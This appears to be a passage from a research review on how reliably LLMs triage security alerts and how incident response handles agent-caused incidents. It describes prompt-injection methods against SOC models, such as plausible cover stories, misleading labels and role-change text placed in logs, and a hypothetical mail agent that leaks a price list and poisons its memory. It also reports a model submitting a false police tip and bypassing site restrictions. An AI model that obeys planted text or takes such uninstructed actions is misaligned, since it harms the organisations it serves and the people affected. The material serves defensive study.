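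Agreement seems to be lower when the model has to search through code. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three identical runs. Gemini came close, but the paper compares some of the others to a coin flip. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, agreement with the most common verdict ranged from 70 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the setup. Those figures are less reassuring than they look because, if there are two possible verdicts, ten random verdicts would agree with their own majority 62 percent of the time on average.

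Total scores can also make a model look steadier than it is. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 ten times each on the same material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the confidence intervals around their scores were at most 0.02 wide for extracting facts from threat reports and up to 0.06 wide for supplying facts about hacker groups from memory. But two runs with the same score can make different mistakes. For example, each might find 80 of 100 vulnerabilities but miss a different 20. The intervals also describe the average over repeated runs, which varies less than the score from a single run.

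Two studies of grading give indirect evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and all eight verdicts matched for 91 percent of the runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an LLM gave the same grade as before on 71 of 82 items. In the same study, a specialised decision model graded one set of answers five times and changed about 3 percent of its verdicts, all on items where it had put the probability close to 50 percent. If that also holds for alerts, a SOC using a model that gives usable probabilities could tell which verdicts are likely to change.

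Changing the workflow or the model has a larger effect. Tsegai and colleagues used 225 attack alerts to compare five workflows that organised the investigation differently. All five caught the same 32 attacks and missed the same 26, but they disagreed on the other 167, or 74 percent. They agreed much more often on harmless alerts, with all five dismissing 879 of 1,022. Each workflow ran only once per alert, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, and the workflows might disagree less on other kinds of attack.

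Different models can also judge the same messages differently. In *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1.0 percent of one set of phishing messages and GPT-4o missed 99.8 percent. Both models are old, but a gap that large is a good reason to repeat the tests whenever a company changes models.

Risk ratings vary less between models. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* had five models rate 18 answers from a fictional supplier on a scale from 0 to 10. The study reports that ratings were stable over repeated runs but gives no figure. The models' averages ran from 1.50 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 2.92 for ChatGPT 5. On the supplier's handling of vulnerabilities, Llama 4 Scout gave 1.8 and ChatGPT 4.6. The 50 human professionals also disagreed a good deal, with an average rating of 3.60 and a standard deviation of 2.44.

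Running the model several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce random variation, but it adds to the delay. Reading every alert three times would raise the number of workers the SOC needs from 25 to 75. In a study by Tsegai and colleagues, a workflow that took a majority vote over three investigations used more than five times as many tokens as the cheapest workflow and missed 31 more attacks.

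A model can also be perfectly consistent and wrong every time. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) ran the same cases repeatedly through several models. Given only the alert and an overview of the logs, every model classified the malicious cases as benign. With a more structured workflow, GPT-5-mini identified every malicious case but consistently called the harmless ones "uncertain".

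### How to test for unequal treatment

In a counterfactual pair test, the tester copies an event, changes one detail that shouldn't matter, and has the model judge both versions separately. The flip rate is

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with two different verdicts}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose a SOC changes the employee's name in 1,000 past alerts and 50 verdicts change, a flip rate of 5 percent. Some of those verdicts would have changed anyway. If 30 change when the model reads the original alerts twice, the name probably accounts for only about 20. The direction of the changes also matters. If 45 of the 50 go from harmless to suspicious, the new name makes the model more likely to call an alert suspicious. An even split looks more like noise.

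The pair test doesn't require anyone to know the right verdict. Comparing the false-negative rates of two groups does:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{missed attacks}_A}{\text{all attacks}_A} - \frac{\text{missed attacks}_B}{\text{all attacks}_B}$$

If the model misses 18 of 120 attacks written in Polish and 6 of 120 written in English, its miss rates are 15 and 5 percent, a gap of 10 percentage points. This test can detect differences that a single edit wouldn't reproduce, such as the way people in two offices write their emails. But most companies have few confirmed attacks to divide into groups, which limits the test.

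A SOC should also compare response times between groups. *AgentShield* (2026) notes that Kurdish text takes 3.87 times as many tokens as English with one OpenAI tokenizer (the software that splits text for the model) and 2.33 times as many with another. The extra tokens add cost but often little delay. They matter more if the system cuts off long inputs, because a Kurdish email would then lose more of its content than an English one.

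### What the tests have found

The most careful evidence concerns wording. Chiba and colleagues collected 622,080 judgements on invented domain names that imitated 64 brands. Attackers choose their own domain names, so a claim such as "not-phishing" in the name proves nothing. The researchers added such a claim to each name and compared it with a control of the same length, such as "not-archived".

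In one setup, with the brand's real domain in the prompt for comparison, Llama 3.3 70B raised alerts on 90.2 percent of the control names but only 44.8 percent of the names that denied being dangerous. Words of approval such as "official" could have the opposite effect, raising the same model's alert rate from 32.3 to 98.0 percent when the prompt left out the real domain. Gemma 3 27B hardly reacted to either kind of claim when the prompt included the real domain.

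The result depended heavily on the choice of control. Without the real domain, "not-phishing" seemed to cut Llama's alerts by 73.4 points compared with the neutral label "daily-record", but slightly increased them compared with "not-archived". Most of the apparent effect therefore did not come from the claim about phishing. Testing a SOC's model with a single, badly chosen pair of labels could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

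The operator's instructions also affect the results. When Llama had only the brand's name for reference, three wordings of the same task produced gaps of 23.3, 50.9 and 64.5 points, so a bias test is valid only for the prompt it used. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that LLM email agents could fail on more than 97 percent of phishing messages when their instructions were optimised to cause failure.

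The domain-name study used fairly small open models that received no web pages or ownership records, but the problem extends beyond domain names. Canale had an automated attacker write cover stories into fields it controlled, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool. Among attacks that Flash-Lite hadn't already dismissed, a cover story got 22 percent dismissed on the first attempt and 56 percent within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17 percent on the first attempt, and the total was still 17 percent after four. These percentages come from only a few dozen attacks, but they show that an ordinary excuse can sway an LLM without any hidden instruction.

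Labels have a similar effect. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked four models to rate defence plans from 1 ("very bad") to 6 ("excellent"). A deliberately poor plan averaged 1.76 under a neutral label and 3.44 when labelled "optimal defender". With looser instructions and numerical scores, the mislabelled plan beat the best one in 71 percent of comparisons. The models showed no overall preference for plans labelled with their own name. Security alerts also carry labels, such as "critical" or "known false positive", although rating plans isn't live analysis. A SOC can test the influence of these labels by removing them.

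On language, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, translated English emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

| Model | Legitimate emails flagged, English | Average for the three translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

For Claude, this is the difference between about 4 and 41 false alarms in 170 emails. Translation may explain part of the gap, because two of the study's three prompts list poor grammar as a sign of phishing, and translated text can read awkwardly. Newer models may do better. The test had only nine phishing emails per language, too few to show much about missed attacks, since one miss would change the rate by 11 percentage points.

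There is little direct evidence on other details. None of these experiments tests the effect of changing an employee's name, swapping one genuine sender for another, or reordering the same log lines. The results on wording and labels make such effects plausible, but they can't show how large the effects would be or which employees they would disadvantage.

### When different treatment is justified

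Similar events should sometimes be treated differently. A failed login on an administrator's account deserves more suspicion than one on a guest account, because an attacker who got into the administrator's account could do far more damage. An engineer who opens a production system at 03:00 while on call deserves less suspicion than one who isn't on call.

Removing context to make the model look fair can weaken detection. Identity tables link records from different systems, for example by matching a device to its owner. When Canale withheld these tables, the share of attacks that Flash-Lite's triage passed to an analyst fell from 30 to 21 percent, and false alarms did not fall. The source of the context also matters. An on-call schedule is better evidence than a log entry claiming that someone is on call, because an attacker can write the entry but normally can't change the schedule.

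A SOC therefore has to decide before testing which details may affect a verdict. Privileges, duties and the value of the data usually should, while a surname shouldn't. Some details are harder to classify. The country of a sign-in is useful evidence of a stolen password, but it also singles out employees who often visit family abroad. Night work may be suspicious in one department but routine in another. In such cases, the SOC can compare false alarms and missed attacks between groups of employees, and use each person's normal pattern instead of one rule for the whole company.

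The test set also needs pairs of alerts that should get different verdicts. A model that labels every alert harmless has a flip rate of zero when the surname changes, so it would pass a test made up only of irrelevant edits. Testers can change a guest account to an administrator's, or delete the on-call entry from the schedule, to check whether the model responds to details that should matter.

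## How often does an LLM misclassify security incidents, and what do the errors cost?

A fast, repeatable and even-handed classification can still be wrong. AI-driven incident recognition only works if the model puts events in the right class, because the class determines what the SOC does next. With the clerk's stolen password, the model could make three kinds of error. A fourth kind, the false alarm, can occur only when the sign-in is harmless.

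| Error | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attack | The model closes the alert as harmless | Nobody investigates, and the attacker keeps the account |
| False alarm | The model reports a travelling employee's sign-in as a takeover | An analyst loses time, or software locks the employee out |
| Wrong severity | The model rates the takeover as minor | The alert waits until morning while the attacker enters payments |
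| Wrong type | The model labels the takeover a forgotten password | The help desk resets the password but leaves the forwarding rule in place |

A missed attack is usually the most harmful error, partly because, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, a closed alert may get no further review. A false alarm does more harm when software acts on it. In Canale's simulation, 2 of the 16 automatic containment actions a day hit harmless activity. The main triage experiments test only whether a model escalates or closes an alert, so they measure missed attacks and false alarms but not errors in severity or incident type.

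### Why most flagged alerts are harmless

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 20 come from real attacks. A model catches 95 percent of the attacks and clears 98 percent of the harmless alerts. It therefore flags 19 attacks, along with 2 percent of the other 9,980 alerts, or about 200. The share of real attacks among the flagged alerts is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 20}{0.95 \times 20 + 0.02 \times 9{,}980} = \frac{19}{218.6} \approx 0.087$$

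The analysts get about 219 alerts, of which about 9 percent are real. The model also closes one attack that nobody sees.

The share of real attacks in the queue is so low because of the base rate, the proportion of attacks among all alerts, which is 0.2 percent here. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue. Catching more attacks hardly raises the share, which is still 9 percent at 99 percent detection. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 percent instead raises it to 49 percent.

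Overall accuracy is misleading when only 0.2 percent of alerts are attacks. The model gets 98.0 percent of the alerts right, but software that closed every alert would get 99.8 percent right and miss every attack.

A queue of mostly false alarms can still save an analyst a lot of work. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts an hour for one analyst. At that rate, the analyst would need about 18 hours to review a queue of 219 alerts, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000.

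### When to send an uncertain alert to a person

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) calls triage cost-sensitive, because a missed attack and a needless investigation don't cost the same. Suppose the model gives an alert a probability $p$ of being an attack. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of missing an attack and $C_{FP}$ the cost of investigating a harmless alert. Closing the alert has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, and escalating it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Escalating is cheaper when

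$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a needless investigation costs $50 and a missed attack costs $10,000, the SOC should escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is above 50/10,050, or about 0.5 percent. That includes an alert that is 99 percent likely to be harmless.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1 percent of the alerts rated at 1 percent are attacks. Suppose the model rates 1,000 alerts at 0.2 percent, but 20 of them are attacks. The rule closes all 1,000, and the 20 missed attacks cost $200,000. Investigating the 980 harmless alerts would have cost $49,000. If the model instead rated every harmless alert at 2 percent, every alert would go to the analysts and the SOC would save nothing.

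Canale measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. A perfect score is 0, and answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. The two Gemini models' stated confidence scored 0.25 and 0.18. Three versions of a smaller model, which Canale had trained for triage, stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because every training example contained that number, so no confidence threshold could separate risky alerts from safe ones. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, rather than using the number it writes, and calibrating it on past alerts, but did not test this.

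Training can also teach a model the wrong threshold for closing alerts. Canale gave the small model 1 point for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to review. The model lost 1 point for closing an attack and gained half a point for sending it to review. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns $1-2p$ points on average and sending it to review earns $0.5p$, so closing scores higher whenever $p$ is below 0.4. With the costs in the example above, the model should close an alert only when $p$ is below 0.005.

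Before this reward training, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of the alerts from attack types it had not seen in training. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 percent of them across six separate runs. Canale presents the incentive as a likely explanation but could not confirm it, and a fivefold penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced the share of wrongly closed alerts to 13 percent.

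### Benchmarks from 2025

Most of the widely cited scores come from models that newer ones have replaced. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested two skills that support incident recognition. For malware analysis, models answered 609 multiple-choice questions about logs from malicious programs run in an isolated environment, and got 23 to 34 percent right. On reports about attackers and their methods, they scored 43 to 53 percent when given images of the pages, and 5 to 10 points higher when given the text.

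Each question could have up to ten correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose all of them and no others. A model that found three of four signs of an attack scored zero, although an analyst might have found its answer useful. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, also found that models trained to reason at length gained less on these questions than in coding or mathematics. Both findings are about the models of 2025.

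*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* tested LLMs on 350 threat reports of realistic length and found the models inconsistent and overconfident. Worked examples and further training only partly helped. These results also come from older models, including GPT-4o.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) presents a test closer to an investigation. It has 7,542 questions, which an agent answers by following a trail of evidence through 57 tables of logs from a Microsoft cloud environment. A question might start from one suspicious account and ask for something several steps away. Tsegai and colleagues note that this tests whether an agent can find an answer, not whether it would escalate the alert.

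Models have improved considerably on such investigations. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 incidents. GPT-4o answered an average of 58 percent of the questions per incident correctly, GPT-5 81 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 82 percent. But Claude answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents, and GPT-5 in 5. An early mistake often spoiled later answers. For instance, if a model failed to extract a malicious document from the network traffic, it couldn't analyse the document. In a real response, one missing answer could leave the team unaware of the attacker's second way in.

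Recognising an attack may be even harder without an alert to start from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025, since updated) describes a 2026 benchmark by Chona and colleagues in which agents had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. The leading models tested failed badly.

### Triage tests in 2026

Jajodia and colleagues also tested triage on 135 alerts, 55 of them real attacks. GPT-5 caught 52 attacks and cleared all 80 harmless alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 54 attacks but raised 7 false alarms. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 47 attacks and raised 34 false alarms. One of the two datasets had five attacks, and each of the four models tested caught four of them. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent.

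Tsegai and colleagues got far worse results from GPT-4.1, which missed between 40 and 70 percent of the 225 attack alerts, depending on which of five workflows it used. The model was older, but its task was also harder because it had to decide what to search for in a live monitoring system, whereas Jajodia and colleagues gave each model a file of network traffic selected for the alert.

Empty searches explain many of the misses. When every search came back empty, four of the five workflows dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong address or time. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a benchmark of longer investigations, warns agents in its instructions that a lookup with no records doesn't prove that an alert is a false alarm.

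Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one workflow, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and introduced 132 errors.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the earlier workflows did, either positive signs that the event was harmless or a reasonably complete search. With the same GPT-4.1, it missed 7 of the 225 attacks and raised 12 false alarms. In a second simulated company, it caught 19 of 20 attacks with 2 false alarms.

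Most of the improvement may come from the first agent. On a subset of 300 alerts, it caught 50 of 54 attacks alone, as many as the complete system. Adding the other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one but increased token use more than fivefold. Results also varied widely by model. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion weights, matched GPT-4.1's overall score on this subset, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, caught only 5 of the 54 attacks.

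Canale's November 2026 study tested Gemini 4, a current model, in a two-day simulation. Ordinary software had detected 39 attacks and passed the alerts to the model. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for 17. Neither model cited an event missing from the material it received, so invented evidence did not cause the errors.

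The results were much better when fixed rules limited what Gemini 4 could close. The complete system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. The software also raised alerts on linked accounts and devices, so one wrong closure didn't necessarily hide an attack. In the first three simulations, the model's closures hid none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. In three new simulations, they hid 4 of 23. In total, they hid 4 of the 255 attacks that the software had detected.

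Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) report the highest detection rate on a large test in *SIR-Bench*, but they work for Amazon's AWS and tested the company's own agent. They replayed attacks based on past incidents in cloud accounts. The agent caught 97.1 percent of 475 attacks and cleared 73.4 percent of 319 harmless cases. For alerts about malicious files, it cleared fewer than half of the harmless cases.

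All these test sets contain a much larger share of attacks than the 0.2 percent in the earlier example. The next table applies the error rates from these tests to that example's 10,000 alerts, 20 of which are attacks.

| System | Attacks in the test set | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts cleared | Flagged per 10,000 | Real among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, best of five workflows (Tsegai and colleagues) | 18% | 59.6% | 99.9% | 22 | 55% |
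| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 18% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 137 | 14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Jajodia and colleagues) | 41% | 98.2% | 91.3% | 893 | 2% |
| AWS agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 60% | 97.1% | 73.4% | 2,679 | 0.7% |

The AWS agent and AIDA catch almost the same share of attacks, but the AWS agent would give analysts about 20 times as many alerts to read. The systems were tested on different alerts, so the table is not a ranking. GPT-5's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It cleared all 80 harmless alerts in its test, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7 percent, which would mean nearly 370 false alarms here.

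### LLMs in working SOCs

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines what analysts do with a model's verdict, which benchmarks can't show. Two of the researchers worked as SOC analysts at a large university for about 14 months. The researchers built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts a report but can't change anything on the university's systems. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. The study covers 108 tickets from six analysts, and three of the analysts handled 100 of those.

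The analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 91 percent of the tickets, but kept its verdict in only 67 percent. They deleted its recommended action in about a third. They often had context the agent lacked. The agent labeled 40 tickets uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. Such tunnels are ordinary on a network where students run their own devices, though they could be suspicious in a bank.

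In seven tickets, the agent reported an attack and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Banstola and colleagues judged one of these a clear error by the agent. The alert included the fingerprint of a known malicious program as background information, and the agent reported the program as if it were on the computer. The other six tickets could reasonably be classified as either attacks or harmless.

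No analyst changed a verdict from harmless to malicious. The agent may have missed no attacks, or the analysts may have accepted its mistakes, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to find out. The analysts had read the agent's draft before deciding, so their agreement does not measure its accuracy. Only experienced analysts had access to the agent, and they chose which tickets to give it.

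Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent's heaviest users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time per ticket. This evidence is fairly weak because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The usage data is firmer. Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where the agent had found its evidence, so analysts could check a result without repeating the search. After that change, analysts used the agent on 105 more tickets.

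Two other studies found benefits when people and models worked together. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or introduced errors, but when analysts worked with the model, the summaries took less effort and became more consistent. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found that help from an LLM led to fewer false alarms on phishing emails and fewer missed attacks in intrusion detection. Their 58 participants were not experts, and experts would have less to gain.

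Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC workers from 17 organisations who had used LLMs. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as reports, but rejected them for detecting and analysing incidents. The traditional complaint about SOC tools was false alarms, but as the interviewees delegated more to LLMs, they worried more that people would miss attacks by relying on the models too heavily. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of these opinions concern older models.

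Vendors' figures are less informative. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) reports positive feedback on 89 percent of user interactions with Microsoft's system for recommending verdicts and responses. A user can give positive feedback on a recommendation to close an alert without knowing that the alert signaled a real attack. A later Microsoft paper, *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), acknowledges that the industry's public documentation usually promotes what products can do without explaining how they work.

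### Are people or ordinary rules more accurate?

Good figures for human analysts are scarce. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts catch 85 to 90 percent of attacks and clear 70 to 80 percent of false alarms. By that estimate, the AWS agent misses fewer attacks than people do and raises about as many false alarms. But the human estimate comes from operational data that the paper doesn't describe, while the agent's score comes from simulations. A fair comparison would test both on the same alerts.

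Two AWS engineers, with time to think, labelled each case in the benchmark and gave the same verdict 94.2 percent of the time. Some of a model's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which competent people differ. People's accuracy may also depend on how many of the alerts they read are false. *Cry Wolf* (2020) tested this by having 51 people classify alerts, of which 50 percent were false for one group and 86 percent for the other. In the base-rate example, 99.8 percent are false.

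Human analysts also leave many alerts unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening* includes a measure of the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. If a team opens 60 percent of its alerts in no particular order and catches 90 percent of the attacks among them, it finds 54 percent of all attacks. An LLM that reads every alert and catches 80 percent of attacks would find more, even though it would score lower than the team in a test where both read the same alerts.

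Ordinary rules are a stronger alternative to LLMs than they may seem. Canale's simulation compared three detection methods that did not use an LLM. Simple signatures, which compare single events with known bad patterns, found 73 percent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Rules with the kind of exceptions a SOC adds over time found 60 percent, with 62 false alarms a day. Software that combined weak signals about linked people, devices and services found 71 percent, with 19 false alarms a day.

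In separate runs of the complete system, adding Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, which saved analysts work. Detection stayed at 61 percent, and the model could not have raised it because it never receives the attacks that the detectors miss. The system detected 88 percent of attacks of the types Canale had tuned the rules for, but only 17 percent of other types.

Escalating every alert from two web-server rules would have beaten AIDA on its main test. It would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample with no false alarms, whereas AIDA caught 218 and raised 12 false alarms. Nobody could have known to pick those two rules without the labels, and the shortcut would fail against a different attack. Still, a SOC should compare an LLM with the best rules its analysts could write, because a high score may only show that the alerts were easy to sort.

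### Attackers who write the evidence

A SOC model has to read text that attackers wrote, such as the username in a failed login, the path of a malicious program or the words of a phishing email. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that attackers therefore need no special way to deliver a prompt injection, because the SOC's own logging passes their text to the model.

The paper tested GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, on 200 logs per condition. Direct commands to override its instructions didn't work, and the most effective attack on classification was text that tried to give the model a different role. Canale also found that fixed commands were weak against newer models. Flash-Lite missed one attack because of them, and Gemini 4 missed none.

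Plausible excuses worked better, as in the earlier results on wording. Limiting what the models could close cut the success rate of Canale's automated attacker from 56 to 30 percent against Flash-Lite and from 17 to 8 percent against Gemini 4. The attacker saw the verdict after each attempt, which a real intruder usually wouldn't, but an intruder who knew which model the SOC used could practise on a copy of it.

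The same method hid none of the seven attacks it targeted when it was used against the complete system. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each time another alert remained that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attempts are too few to show that the system is safe, because even if such attacks succeeded 35 percent of the time, all seven would fail about one time in 20.

Common defences include marking log text as untrusted, cleaning suspicious fields and restricting the model to a few possible answers. None of them stops a believable lie from misleading the model, and removing every field an attacker can write would also remove much of the evidence. A better defence is to check claims against records the attacker can't change. If a command line contains a claim that the operations team approved a tool, ordinary code can search the change records for the approval. Tsegai and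 colleagues suggest giving their agents access to such records, along with maintenance schedules and account roles.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* found summaries substantially more vulnerable to manipulation than classification or recommended fixes, yet the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues trust LLMs most readily with reporting. An analyst who reads only a manipulated summary may close the alert themselves, so requiring human approval wouldn't help. Showing the original log entries beside the summary would let the analyst notice, for example, that the only evidence that a tool is approved is a sentence in its own command line.

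## Can standard incident response handle an incident that an LLM causes?

A response can't begin until someone recognises the incident. Nelson and colleagues use a legal definition of a cybersecurity incident that doesn't require an attacker, so it can cover an agent that deletes a database. The definition fits less well when an agent does something unwanted but leaves every system and file intact.

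In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave such events the name "control incidents". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that breach limits set by its operator. The limits may define the task or protect human oversight, and may be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

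An incident is a cybersecurity incident if its target is a system or the system's information, and a control incident if its source is the AI. The agencies say the two categories partly overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both kinds of incident. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery when it shouldn't may cause only a control incident.

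The word "uninstructed" also excludes prompt injection. If an agent acts on an instruction that an attacker planted, the agencies treat the action as instructed. Applied to four events, the definitions give these results:

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker signs in with a clerk's stolen password | Yes | No, because no agent is involved |
| A mail assistant leaks a file after reading a planted message | Yes | No, because an attacker instructed it |
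| An agent deletes a live database during a code freeze | Yes | Yes |
| An agent offers customers a discount nobody approved | Only if it breaks the law or a security or acceptable-use rule | Yes, if the action is significant |

The unapproved discount would probably raise no alarm in a SOC. The agent uses its own account and the email tool the company gave it, and it writes to real customers from the usual address. A payment to a genuine supplier on the wrong terms would look just as normal. Monitoring rules compare an action with what the account is allowed to do and usually does, but these actions are wrong because they don't match the task. A SOC can detect that mismatch only if it also has a record of the task.

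The distinction isn't much help in the first hour, either. An analyst who discovers that an agent has sent out a file doesn't yet know whether a planted message caused it, and so can't tell which definition applies. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop, proposes a similar division, with one workstream for attacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunction. A company would do better to use one opening procedure for any agent that has done something it shouldn't, and to settle the category once it knows the cause.

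### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was a police page with a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time.

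Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The police website flagged the tip as spam, for reasons officials did not explain, and it never reached the homicide investigators. The flag prevented harm, but it also made anyone in the department less likely to read the tip and wonder where it came from. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until then, and afterwards found it in their records. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

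Anthropic described this and other cases in a public report on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers sensitive forms submitted on real websites, commands run on a server, and restrictions that Claude bypassed. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the incidents it had disclosed in July and September, which included unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

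Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic withheld many details and the names of the organisations, partly at the organisations' request, so outsiders can't assess most of the cases. The false tip is better documented because the police found it in their own records.

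It is debatable whether the tip was a control incident. Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages and had not forbidden it to use forms. But the agencies' definition includes implicit limits, and an operator who bans destructive submissions presumably doesn't want invented evidence submitted in a murder case. To qualify, the tip must also be "significant", which depends on its severity, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. It is even less clear that a SOC would have called the tip a cybersecurity incident, since the model used a public form in the ordinary way.

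Anthropic later reported what the model had written and what instructions it had received, so a lack of records doesn't seem to explain the 72 days. A company that only rents a model often knows less about what its agent did, and may have nobody assigned to look.

### A mail assistant sends out a price list

A hypothetical case shows what happens to each stage of a standard incident response. A 600-person company uses a mail agent that can read an employee's messages, search shared files and send replies. On Tuesday morning, a message arrives from someone claiming to be a new supplier. It contains an instruction meant for the agent.

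An employee named Priya asks the assistant to answer her routine supplier mail. The assistant reads a message from a stranger, finds next year's confidential price list in a shared folder and sends it to the stranger. It also saves a note that this supplier should receive future price lists. The note goes into the assistant's memory, a store of text that it rereads in later sessions. On Friday, the stranger writes back to ask about the prices, and Priya calls the security operations center (SOC).

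The team has ordinary procedures to follow, such as CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which give US civilian agencies a standard way to identify, coordinate, remediate, recover from and track incidents. Every stage still has a purpose in this case, but several of the usual actions have no effect on the assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that such traditional playbooks fail when the system is an autonomous AI, which is too strong a claim for this case.

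The agencies' ten key practices cover similar stages:

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical limits on what agents can do; 2. Staff who are ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected behaviour; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gathering, keeping and studying evidence; 6. Limiting and stopping what the agent is doing |
| Recover | 7. Checking and improving containment before agents return to work |
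| Report | 8. Working with the people affected; 9. Telling the government; 10. Informing the public |

The leak falls outside the agencies' definition of a control incident because an attacker planted the message, but most of the practices would still help the company.

### Detection: whose action was it?

Ordinary monitoring looks for stolen accounts, malicious programs and traffic to unusual places. But on Tuesday, Priya's account was genuine, the assistant was an approved program, and it replied to someone who had written first. A filter that searches outgoing mail for confidential labels would have caught the price list only if somebody had labelled it confidential.

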